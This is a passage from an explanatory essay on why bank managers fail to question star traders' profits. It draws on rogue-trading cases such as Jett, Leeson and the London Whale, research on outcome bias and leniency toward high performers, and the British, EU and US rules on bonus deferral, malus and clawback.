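There were grounds for putting it higher than 5%. In a 1996 settlement, *In the Matter of Edward A. Cerullo*, the SEC faulted Cerullo for not adequately investigating Jett's "tremendous increase in profits", a finding he neither admitted nor denied. The SEC also alleged that Jett's 1992 profits were about double the most Kidder had ever made from strips, and that his first supervisor, Melvin Mullin, had not investigated them. A manager who knew the desk's history could easily have compared the profits with past results, but as they grew more doubtful,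 they also grew more valuable to him.

Barings had a rule of paying out half its profits as bonuses, so every £10 million of false profit that Nick Leeson reported would have added £5 million to staff bonuses. This would have benefited the few people who could have stopped him, along with many who had no power over Singapore. The rule does not show how much any of Leeson's own managers received, or that they failed to act because of money. The internal auditor who advised Barings to keep him wrote about the Singapore business's profitability, which a loyal employee might care about without thinking of his own bonus.

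### Stars who can leave

The risk that a star will leave also affects how much a bank can learn about him. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) models firms competing for people whose talent is unknown at first, even to themselves. Talent, or "alpha", here means the ability to earn high returns without running equally high risks. Someone without it can earn the same returns for a while, but only by exposing his firm to losses that appear later. An employer learns how good someone is if he stays until a project finishes, but the result reveals less if he leaves before then.

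An example based on the two-period version that Acharya and colleagues presented in 2015 shows why he might leave. Suppose four people in ten are talented. A talented person produces $1 million on a risky project and an untalented person produces $200,000, while either produces $300,000 on a safe project. Firms compete for staff, so they pay each person what they expect him to produce.

Someone who stays has a 40% chance of proving his talent and earning $1 million next year, and a 60% chance of showing that he lacks it and being moved to a safe project that pays $300,000. If he leaves early, suppose his result has only a one in five chance of reflecting his ability. He can then expect to earn $616,000 next year after a good result and $456,000 after a bad one. His average pay falls from $580,000 to $520,000, but a cautious person may accept that to avoid the risk of earning only $300,000.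 His new employer will give him another risky project even after a bad result, because he might still be talented, so untalented people run risky projects for longer than they should.

In this way each firm gives its rivals' staff what Acharya and colleagues call an "escape route". People who do prove their talent can use outside offers to capture all the extra value they produce. The paper quotes the financial journalist Gillian Tett, who wrote in 2009 that banks' pay committees "feel utterly trapped" by stars who can leave whenever someone offers them more.

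This result is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on traders. It cites research showing that the share of top American executives who spent their whole careers at one company fell from 70% in 1940–67 to 30% in 1990–2003, but most of these executives did not work in finance. In one extension of the model, changing jobs also helps people find firms that suit them better, and this benefit can outweigh the harm.

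The theory fits a trader who takes large risks openly better than one who hides losses. A trader who has sold insurance against a market crash can leave the position to his successor, and nobody will call it fraud. But a trader with fictitious trades on his books can hardly leave, because whoever takes over will find them. Jett had to keep entering new exchanges to stop his profits from disappearing, and Jérôme Kerviel was reluctant even to take a holiday. A manager's fear of losing a star by asking questions therefore applies mainly to honest traders, since the trader he most needs to question may be the least able to leave.

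### A veto that loses its force

A bank can try to get around the manager's incentives by having a risk manager whose pay does not depend on the desk ask the questions. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, examines when this arrangement fails. In their model, a trader proposes one of two assets, and a risk manager can refuse it. Both assets have the same average return, but the riskier one earns the trader more if it succeeds. Public information indicates which is more likely to do well. The risk manager then weighs his own reward if the proposed asset succeeds against the cost of the capital it would tie up.

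Suppose the information is right 70% of the time and favours the safer asset, and the risk manager earns the same amount whichever asset succeeds. In a simple version of the model, he is three-sevenths as likely to approve the riskier asset as the safer one, and the riskier asset is three-sevenths as likely to succeed. The trader will still propose the riskier asset if its success would pay her more than about 5.4 times as much as the safer asset's. If she didn't need his approval, about 2.3 times as much would be enough.

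The veto restrains the trader, but if her bonus is large enough, she keeps proposing the riskier asset because an occasional approval makes up for many refusals. The veto is also weaker if the risk manager shares in the gains. If the riskier asset paid him twice as much as the safer one, the trader would propose it once it paid her 2.7 times as much. In this model, the risk manager's independence therefore depends on his pay as well as his position in the organisation.

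Landier and colleagues also allowed the trader in their model to reward the risk manager for being lenient, for instance by helping him into a better-paid job as a trader. The wider the gap between their pay, the more easily she can afford to do this. UBS had a similar problem, since some of the operations staff nearest to Kweku Adoboli's desk hoped to join the front office. This incentive can exist whenever a person's next job may depend on the goodwill of the people he checks, even if nobody offers him anything improper.

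A bank can support the risk manager by charging a desk more for capital when the evidence is against the desk's plans. UBS did not do this before the 2008 financial crisis. In a shareholder report that Landier and colleagues quote, the bank said it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for how they used it.

This model is also theoretical, and it leaves out an important difficulty in the trading scandals by assuming that the risk manager knows which asset the trader has chosen. Barry Finer, the risk manager in Cerullo's division, did not know that Jett's profits came from exchanges with the Federal Reserve, so he could not have vetoed those exchanges. He also reported to the man whose bonus depended on the profits.

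Control staff may have more personal reasons to avoid asking questions. Falkenstein writes that Jett admitted to swearing at auditors and back-office staff who questioned his accounting or looked at his books without permission. A junior accountant who asks risks an unpleasant confrontation with the firm's most successful trader and gets no bonus for it.

### Managers who asked, and managers who paid

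At Kidder, Cerullo had millions of dollars to gain from silence, yet he repeatedly sent people to ask about Jett's profits. Weighing the gains and losses of asking does not fully explain this. One explanation is that a manager has a third choice besides pressing for an answer and staying silent, which is to ask a mild question through a subordinate. This takes little effort, offends nobody and leaves some evidence that the manager was paying attention. It would explain why the questions stopped at the first reassuring answer, but nothing in the case establishes that Cerullo thought this way, and he may simply have trusted the answers.

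Kidder's questions in 1993 also failed to reveal the truth, whereas the calculation assumed that asking would reveal it. Suppose that asking had only a one in three chance of exposing a false profit, and that a manager who got a wrong answer suffered as much in the end as one who never asked. In the first example, the manager would need $32 million at stake, instead of $13 million, before asking was worthwhile. Poor questions make silence more attractive because the manager loses as much by asking them as by asking good ones, but prevents less harm.

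Managers who failed to ask well enough could lose a great deal. Cerullo's fine was trivial compared with his pay, but he also lost his job. The Los Angeles Times' *Supervisor of Fired Kidder Star Quits* (1994) reported that he resigned after 15 years at the firm. His total loss may well have exceeded the $5 million in the example, though he also had more to gain.

Pay explains a manager's silence less well when a fraud is bound to come out soon, as Jett's and Leeson's were. If the manager in the first example were certain to be held responsible when the fraud came out, his expected loss would rise from $75,000 to $250,000, and he would do better to ask. He might still stay silent if he expected to move on first, though Mullin moved in February 1993 and the SEC still suspended him. More likely, managers did not believe they were looking at a fraud, so they had no reason to wonder when it would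 end.

### Bank chiefs with plenty to lose

If managers fail to ask questions because they have too little to lose, those with large personal stakes should run safer banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this by comparing 95 American banks during the 2008 crisis. At the end of 2006, the banks' chief executives held shares and options with a median value of $35.6 million, about eight times their annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million.

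Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did no better, and by some measures they did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief's stake by how many dollars he would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. A stake larger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between chiefs, was associated with a return on the bank's shares that was 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The percentage of the bank that a chief owned had no significant connection with these returns. Larger cash bonuses and options were not associated with worse results once the comparison allowed for differences such as the banks' size.

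This finding is evidence against blaming the crisis on bonuses alone, but it is weaker evidence about trading desks, because the study covered chief executives and the next four highest-paid executives at each bank, and most desk managers rank well below them. A chief executive with a large shareholding may also have acquired it by taking risks that had been profitable until then. And shareholders can gain from risks that endanger a bank, because depositors, lenders and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the loss.

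By the end of 2008, the chief executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. These losses do not prove that their pay was balanced overall, because an executive who had already received enough from cash bonuses and share sales could still have made money overall. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledged that executives had taken large sums in both forms.

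The chiefs' dealings in their own shares are more revealing. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no general rush to sell, though a chief who knew that his bank's profits hid a disaster would have tried to. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no sales, and the study found none who had hedged against a fall with the usual financial contracts. They appear to have thought the danger was small, and even a very large loss counts for little in the manager's sum when p is close to zero.

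## Are high performers judged more leniently?

The bank chiefs who kept their shares until 2008 had a strong financial reason to find out whether their banks' profits were sound, so pay alone does not explain why they thought the danger was small. People may judge a successful person more kindly even when they gain nothing from the success. Psychologists can test this by asking volunteers to judge a stranger's decision and varying only the outcome.

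### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they were told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they were told the man died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it.

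The bias appeared in all five of their experiments.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | Average advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
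| 4 | 25 of the 29 | The doctor's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after a win, less after a loss |

In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

A fair roulette wheel decided the gambles, so a win could not be a sign that the man choosing had noticed something the description left out, as a patient's survival might be for a doctor. The students rated his choice to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. What the gamble would have paid also affected their ratings when he took the $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have failed and 9.3 when it would have paid off. People may likewise judge a manager who refuses a trader a higher limit more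 harshly if the market then moves the trader's way.

The fifth experiment is the closest to a manager's situation, because the students decided how much authority to give someone. Each imagined that another student had twice chosen a deck of cards for the two of them, and that a red card paid each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the other person choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

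In half of the versions, the other student started with the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card, which suggests the deck is short of red ones, but not after drawing a red card. So the loser had made the better choice, but the students still trusted the winner more.

These were small experiments on students, with imaginary money, and six in ten of the students in the last one did not change their minds. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) publicly registered their plan and then repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or repeat an earlier rating. Average ratings were higher after a success than after a failure, by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. If ratings follow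 a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than one who read about a failure 71% of the time in the first comparison and 78% in the second.

The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count, though that estimate is less precise and could plausibly be as low as 0.21. Telling managers to ignore results is therefore unlikely to be enough.

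Nobody in these experiments had broken a rule. A manager who overrates a lucky trader's judgement might still react strongly to evidence of dishonesty, so we have to look to the studies of misconduct to learn whether high performers are judged more leniently when they break rules.

### Unethical employees who get results

Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, proposed that unethical behaviour causes conflict, which leads people to ostracise (ignore or exclude) the colleague responsible, and that good performance weakens this process. Their three field studies supported the idea. They surveyed 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees, according to Eckert (2016), in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*.

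In The Irish Times' *Wake-up Call*, the researchers called the result a "double standard" and said it held even in organisations with a strong ethical reputation. But they could not assign employees at random to be good or bad at their jobs. Someone whose colleagues shun him may perform worse because of it, although the third study reduced this problem by collecting its data at different times. Colleagues may also benefit from a high performer's work, so these surveys don't show how people with nothing at stake would treat him. The surveys also measured shunning, such as refusing to eat lunch with someone, which is quite different from reporting him.

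In a field study of 587 employees and 124 supervisors at a large American telecommunications company, supervisors also judged unethical acts less harshly when the employee performed better. Two further studies tested this in experiments, one of them with two samples of working adults, who presumably had no stake in the results of the employees they were judging. The supervisors' focus on results also influenced how much weight they gave their disapproval when deciding whom to recommend for promotion.

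Fehr, Baer and colleagues, in *The role of moral decoupling in the causes and consequences*, argued that misleading a customer, or otherwise acting unethically for the firm's benefit, improves an employee's performance rating only if the supervisor judges morality and performance separately. A manager who judges them separately can sincerely say that a trader is careless with the rules and also the best on the desk. They tested the argument on pairs of supervisors and employees and in two experiments.

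Some people are harder on a successful colleague. Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining* (2018) describes a later survey of 741 people by Quade, Greenbaum and Mary Mawritz. Employees who thought they were more ethical than a similar coworker felt contempt or disgust towards that person, especially if they also thought the coworker performed better. They were then more likely to insult or exclude the coworker.

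The two results may be compatible. The later study asked people to compare themselves with someone in a similar job, so a successful cheat was also a rival. A manager does not compete with his own trader, and he usually looks better when the trader does well. If this explanation is right, resentment is most likely among the peers who have the least power to investigate, and managers may dismiss their reports as envy.

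Being lenient can also feel good in itself. The University of Georgia's *Showing leniency with misconduct at work leads to conflicting emotions* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted half of almost 200 freelance workers to think about leniency, then asked them all to evaluate substandard work by their peers. The prompted group punished less and felt prouder and more engaged, but also guiltier and more exhausted. In three other experiments reported by HR Dive, Marie Mitchell and colleagues found that employees may react badly to a lenient leader, especially if they think the leniency is unfair. Neither set of experiments was about high performers, but they suggest that managers can have a motive for leniency besides their bonuses.

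### Hockey coaches and rule breakers

Wakeman, Yang and Moore (2025), in *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, studied professional ice hockey, where referees record every penalty and coaches decide how long each player spends on the ice. This let them avoid relying, as surveys do, on people's opinions of who behaves unethically. They were partly prompted by the UBS case. They write that Kweku Adoboli's supervisors regularly praised and promoted him and tripled his pay in the year before his arrest.

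Researchers analysed 213,850 player appearances over six National Hockey League seasons. For each game, they compared a player's time on the ice with his penalty minutes over the previous five games, controlling for his recent performance, his familiarity with the coach, and fixed differences between players, coaches and seasons. Playing time rose with penalty minutes up to a total of about nine, then fell as penalty minutes increased further.

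The effect was tiny. Each penalty minute up to the turning point was associated with less than three extra seconds on the ice, so a player with nine penalty minutes got about 24 seconds more than one with none, compared with an average playing time of almost 17 minutes. The effect also appeared only for minor offences, such as tripping an opponent. Major penalties, mostly for acts that could injure someone, had no clear connection with playing time. The effect disappeared in playoff games and after five straight wins.

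Teams with more penalties in a game were less likely to win it, so the coaches do not seem to have been rewarding something that helped them. In a separate experiment, Wakeman and colleagues found that people favoured moderate rule breakers partly because they saw them as more committed to the team.

The main comparison in the hockey data adjusts for how well a player had been playing but not for how long. A player who has recently spent more time on the ice has more opportunity to commit offences, and his coach will probably keep playing him. The experiment only partly fixes this weakness. The hockey comparison also concerns open rule-breaking that a referee has already punished, and it measures favour towards rule breakers instead of leniency towards stars. The limits on this favour may be the more useful finding. If coaches stop indulging rule breakers when an offence is serious or a game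 matters more, a bank manager who understood the seriousness of a breach might do so too.

### Who keeps a job after misconduct?

Dismissing an employee affects a firm more than answering a survey does, so dismissal records show how much misconduct firms actually tolerate. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied American financial advisers, including those who sell investments. Their data covered 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and the share was more than 15% at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

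About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry, and PLANADVISER reported that they did so within a year. So of every 100 advisers who commit misconduct, about 72 stay in the industry, including 50 who keep their jobs and 22 who soon find new ones. Rehiring them is risky because past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

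These figures do not show that the half who stayed were the ones who brought in the most money. The firms may have kept advisers whose offences were minor or whose guilt was doubtful, and some advisers change jobs every year for ordinary reasons. Egan and colleagues also found that the offenders' new employers paid less and had more past misconduct of their own, so an offender who got another job often did not get an equally good one. They suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's record, which would be a different problem from a respectable bank protecting its star.

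Michael Housman and Dylan Minor's 2015 working paper, *Toxic Workers*, used data on 50,000 workers at 11 firms (Fortune, 2015). It counted workers as toxic if an employer had dismissed them for harmful behaviour, which could include harassment, fraud or violence (Working Capital Review, *The Financial Cost of a Toxic Worker*). These workers tended to look more productive than their colleagues. Palmquist, in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company*, explains that they worked faster but not better, and compares them to a rogue trader whose supervisors fail to recognise him as one while the profits are coming in.

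Avoiding one toxic worker saved a firm an estimated $12,489, more than twice the $5,303 it gained by hiring someone from the most productive 1%, according to HR Dive. But all the workers were hourly staff in front-line service jobs, where even an excellent employee can add only limited value. The ratio could be much higher or lower for traders, because both their profits and their losses can be thousands of times larger.

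The study is also limited as evidence about leniency because it counts as toxic only people whom a firm eventually dismissed, which leaves out anyone whose behaviour the firm forgave. If firms forgive productive offenders, the dismissed group contains too few of them, and the true link between productivity and misconduct is stronger than the study found. To measure leniency, a researcher would need a list of everyone who committed comparable offences, showing how productive each person was beforehand and how the firm responded.

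### Getting used to small breaches

A manager's leniency may also grow over time. Suppose a trader has a limit of $100 million and exceeds it by 10%. Nothing bad happens, so the manager lets it pass and comes to think of $110 million as normal. If each later breach is 10% larger than the last, the tenth brings the position to $259 million. That is more than two and a half times the original limit, even though the manager never accepted an increase of more than 10% at once.

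The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She described how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets as flights kept returning safely. Outcome bias could drive the process, because each safe return makes the decision to fly look better than it was.

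Christian and Kundro, who study misconduct in close-knit, demanding workplaces, describe a similar slide in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Your high performance culture could be creating cheaters*. They say loyalty leads group members to rationalise a colleague's behaviour and look away, which lets it grow. They recommend that managers have a fixed procedure for handling the first small violation.

Managers may plausibly lower their standards as they get used to a trader's breaches, but a history of growing breaches does not prove it. The trader may have become bolder while the manager's standards stayed the same, or the manager may not have known about the later breaches. Jérôme Kerviel's first manager tolerated small intraday bets and only reprimanded him for an overnight one, which fits the theory. But the manager could hardly have got used to the far larger positions that Kerviel hid from him.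 The theory is therefore better at explaining why a manager ignores a visible warning than how a fraud grows to billions.

A proper test would show everyone the same large breach, but show only some of them a series of smaller ones first. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published experiments of this kind in 2009. People who had to approve others' estimates of the money in a jar accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had grown gradually. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct, but it would be unwise to rest the theory on the jar experiments.

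The hockey results are at best indirect evidence. On the teams with the fewest penalties, coaches showed no preference for rule breakers, so local habits may matter. But the reversal after nine penalty minutes suggests that people do not keep accepting more offences, at least when an official announces each one and keeps a running total.

### When does a good record earn trust?

A manager who gives a successful trader extra trust may be reasoning well. Baron and Hershey accepted that results can be fair evidence in two situations. An observer who does not know what information the decision-maker had can treat a good result as a sign that it was useful, and the results of many similar decisions can reveal the odds. Their experiments removed almost all of this uncertainty, but managers face it every day. If a trader has made money in ten different markets over ten years, it would be foolish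 to treat him like a beginner.

They added that results are especially useful when a decision-maker has a reason to lie about what he knew. This makes sense for a surgeon, who can invent a good reason for operating more easily than he can fake a patient's survival. But a trader who enters fictitious trades fakes the result itself, so the evidence that would normally help his manager see through a false explanation is also false.

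How much a record should reassure a manager depends on how easily a dishonest trader could have produced it:

odds of fabrication after seeing the record = odds before × (chance that a fabricator has such a record ÷ chance that an honest trader has it)

Suppose one trader in 500 fabricates profits, and 2% of honest traders have an exceptionally good year. The other figures below are also invented.

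| What the manager has seen | Fabricators with such a record | Honest traders with such a record | Chance that this trader is fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exceptional profit based on the trader's own entries | 50% | 2% | 4.8% |
| An exceptional profit that outsiders have confirmed in cash | 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |

Both traders report the same profit, but the first record should make the manager about 24 times as suspicious as before, while the second should make him much less suspicious. The first trader is still probably honest, and may well be excellent, but the profit is not a good reason for the manager not to check.

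Even a confirmed record is evidence only about what someone checked. Kerviel really had made €1.5 billion by the end of 2007, so confirming the cash would have shown that the money was real, but it would not have justified the risks he took to make it. A long record of sound judgement is equally weak evidence about honesty if nobody has ever looked for dishonesty.

Managers may also stop checking the profits of traders they trust. If a manager checks a trader's profits for five years and then stops, the only evidence for the sixth year is what the trader reported. By the end of the tenth, half of the record that seems to justify the manager's confidence is unchecked. The manager can avoid this by giving a trusted trader more discretion, such as a larger limit or a freer choice of trades, while still having someone outside the desk confirm that the trades exist.

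## Do deferred pay, clawback and profit checks make managers ask?

A manager who has already received a bonus from a trader's profit has little reason to ask anyone outside the desk to confirm the profit. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to change this by making bankers wait longer for their bonuses and making the bonuses easier to lose. Under deferral, the bank pays part of a bonus in later years. Malus lets the bank cancel that part before paying it, and clawback lets the bank recover money already paid.

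### How long a bonus stays at risk

Suppose a British bank awards a senior manager a bonus of £1 million. Until October 2025, the bank had to defer £600,000 of this and wait three years before paying the first instalment. Now it must defer £468,000 (40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest), which it can pay in four yearly instalments. *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, sets these new minimum terms.

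| Time since award | Still unpaid, old rules | Still unpaid, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £360,000 | 0 |
| 5 years | £240,000 | 0 |
| 6 years | £120,000 | 0 |
| 7 years | 0 | 0 |

A bank can use malus only to reduce pay it hasn't yet paid out. It can use clawback to recover the rest, but this is harder if the person has spent the money or moved abroad.

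A manager who receives the same bonus every year builds up a larger unpaid sum. Just after each award, he would have had £3 million unpaid under the old rules and would have £1.17 million under the new ones. The bank may cut any of this money, even a bonus from a year in which nothing went wrong.

This changes the decision of the manager in the earlier example, who had $5 million to lose and would ask about a profit only if he thought it was at least 25% likely to be false. The table below puts that example in pounds and adds his past bonuses to what he could lose. It assumes the bank takes the money whenever a fraud comes to light while he is still answerable for it.

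| What the manager could lose | Total | Suspicion at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Job and reputation only | £5m | 25% |
| These and unpaid bonuses, new rules | £6.2m | 16% |
| These and unpaid bonuses, old rules | £8m | 10% |
| These and seven years of full bonuses | £12m | 6% |
| Job and reputation only, with routine questions | £5m | 4% |

Deferral helps, but in this example routine questions help more than the threat of losing seven years of bonuses. The percentages depend on invented figures, but they suggest that a bank should make it easier for managers to ask, as well as raising the penalty for staying silent.

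Deferral can be weakened when a star changes jobs and his new employer replaces the unpaid bonuses he gives up, which is called a buy-out. Under British rules since 2017, the replacement can also be reduced if the old employer finds misconduct. The 2025 changes exempt small firms from the buy-out rules.

### From the 2009 standards to the present rules

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators in the major economies, set the international baseline. Its implementation standards (FSB, 2009) suggested that large financial firms defer 40% to 60% of the variable pay of people who could materially affect the firm's risk, and more for the most senior. The deferral should last at least three years, and the firm should cancel unpaid amounts if the business did badly. To stop people getting around the rules, firms should make staff promise not to insure or hedge their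 deferred pay, and should set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of the businesses they check. The FSB later described malus and clawback as tools against misconduct as well as imprudent risk-taking.

The European Union went further. Since the end of 2020 it has required deferral of at least four years, and five for senior management at significant banks. Since 2014 it has also capped bonuses at one year's fixed pay, or two if shareholders agree. Britain abolished its version of the cap in 2023. According to the PRA, in 2015 Britain had introduced clawback for at least seven years after an award, and soon afterwards deferral of up to seven years for senior managers, who then had to wait a further 6 to 12 months before selling shares they received.

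The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first proposed cutting the deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to five. They settled on four years for everyone the rules cover, partly to help British banks compete for staff. The PRA found that firms had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years, but less than half within three. The four-year period is less safe than these figures suggest, because the unpaid part of the bonus shrinks every year. If a problem emerges shortly before the last instalment, malus can take only £117,000 of the £1 million bonus. For the other 30% of bad outcomes, the PRA relies on clawback, the manager's later bonuses, and its expectation that banks will freeze the awards of anyone under investigation.

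The more relevant change for managers who fail to ask is a rule that banks must consider cutting pay up the management chain after a bad outcome. Some banks asked how closely a manager had to be connected to the outcome and what would count as a reasonable cut. The PRA declined to give further guidance, saying that firms differ too much. A remuneration committee (the board members who oversee pay) can therefore cut the pay of a manager who never asked where a profit came from, but it can also decide that he was too remote from the outcome. The rule applies to performance years that began after 16 October 2025, so at a bank that follows the calendar year, it first covers bonuses for 2026.

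The United States has no equivalent rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told six federal agencies to prohibit incentive pay that encourages excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and four of them revived the 2016 proposal in 2024. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), the revived proposal would have let institutions recover pay from senior executives and significant risk-takers for at least seven years after it vested if their misconduct had done serious harm. This clawback would have been easier to use against a rogue trader than against a manager who accepted the trader's explanation.

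The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the six agencies to finish the rule, citing numerous concerns that bank supervisors had raised about incentive pay. A month later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four agencies behind the 2024 proposal, withdrew the proposal, according to the ABA Banking Journal. By September 2025 the rule had moved to the agencies' long-term agenda, which The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) took to mean the rule was dead for now. Many large American banks defer pay anyway. By 2011 the biggest were deferring more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay on average. Since late 2023 companies listed in the United States have also had to recover excess incentive pay from executives after correcting their accounts, regardless of who was at fault,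 but this requirement seldom applies to managers of trading desks.

### Did the rules reduce risk?

The evidence on banks' behaviour is mixed. In a 2021 study of Britain's pay code for financial firms, Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that the banks it covered became less risky and contributed less risk to the financial system. More of their chief executives also left without being forced out. But Britain was tightening other bank rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pay code.

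Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks made up for the EU's bonus cap by raising executives' fixed pay. They found no reduction in risk-taking, though they called that evidence only suggestive. Higher fixed pay also weakens malus, because a bank can cancel a deferred bonus but not a salary it has already paid. The PRA hopes that shorter deferral will encourage banks to move pay back into bonuses. If they do, that would partly offset the smaller deferred share.

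Even in theory, longer deferral is not always better. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp modelled a bank that pays a manager to take care over risk. Moderate deferral requirements could improve the manager's effort in some conditions, but very strict ones reduced it. The manager values a bonus less if he has to wait for it, so the bank may find it cheaper to accept less care than to pay him enough to make up for the delay.

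A Bank of England laboratory experiment by Qun Harris, Misa Tanaka and colleagues tested malus more directly. Participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn one. This is discouraging because trading desks usually have targets. All of these studies measured how much risk people or banks take, not whether a manager investigates a profit that somebody else reports. A bank could therefore have become safer since 2009 without its managers asking more questions.

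### How often do banks take pay back?

Nobody publishes a complete count of how often banks cut or recover pay. Under the FSB's standards, firms should disclose how much deferred pay they reduce each year through performance adjustments, but a total does not show whether the bank was punishing a trader, punishing a negligent manager or responding to a poor year. The cases that become public suggest that banks rely mostly on malus, because withholding pay is much easier than recovering it.

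One of the largest examples is Wells Fargo, an American bank that had boasted for years about how many products it sold to each customer. In 2016 it emerged that staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The board took $69 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. Only about $28 million of this was pay that Stumpf had already received. The rest, about $108 million, came from cancelling shares and options that the two had not yet collected.

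The sums were large, but the board acted only after a public scandal. A manager deciding whether to ask an awkward question needs to believe he will lose money if he doesn't, and a few famous cases, all involving disasters, may not persuade him.

### Who explains today's profit?

At most large banks, product control attributes each desk's profit to its sources every day and asks the desk about any large residual. The head of the desk then approves the result. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, introduced in 2016, makes named executives responsible for controlling the businesses they run. They can delegate the checking, but the PRA requires them to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. Edward Cerullo of Kidder, who sent an assistant with no trading experience to ask about Joseph Jett's profits, would have struggled to show that he had done this.

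Even with these duties, a profit can be reported as explained on the trader's word alone. Product control often has to ask the trader what happened, since he knows the trades best. He might say that a client placed a large order, which is a normal explanation for a good day. If the controller types "client order" into the report, the head of the desk sees an explained profit. A better rule would require the controller, for any gain above a set amount, to attach evidence the trader did not produce, such as the client's confirmation or a record of the payment.

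International bank capital rules have added a formal profit test, but its purpose is to decide whether a trading desk can use the bank's own risk model. Each day, the bank must compare the profit the model implies with the profit from revaluing the desk's positions. If the two differ too much over a year, the desk cannot use the model. The revaluation covers only positions held at the previous close and leaves out fees and new trades, so it would have missed Jett's false profits. Jérôme Kerviel's fictitious trades would have appeared in both calculations and might not have caused any difference between them. Britain and the EU have postponed the test until at least 2027.

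A London case suggests that simpler checks, such as whether trades are real, could still fail more than a decade after Kerviel. Travis Klein, a metals trader at the Australian bank Macquarie, was not a star. Between June 2020 and February 2022, he entered more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses. Unwinding his positions cost the bank about $58 million. The FCA fined Macquarie £13 million in 2024 and found that the bank had already known about some of the weaknesses he exploited.

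### JPMorgan's profitable hedge

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the portfolio earned about $1 billion in 2009 and about $450 million in 2011. Most of the 2011 profit came from a bet that paid off when American Airlines' parent company went bankrupt that November.

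A hedge should make money when the assets it protects lose money. The bankruptcy gain was therefore a good reason to ask what JPMorgan had lost elsewhere. If it had lost little or nothing, the portfolio was not working as a hedge. Senate investigators found that the bank had never documented which assets the portfolio was protecting. The bank's managers seem to have treated the gain as a success to repeat.

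The portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and in January it adopted a new model that cut its reported risk by about half. As losses grew, the traders chose favourable values for their positions, and the office's small control team accepted them. JPMorgan later reduced its first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted those values. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

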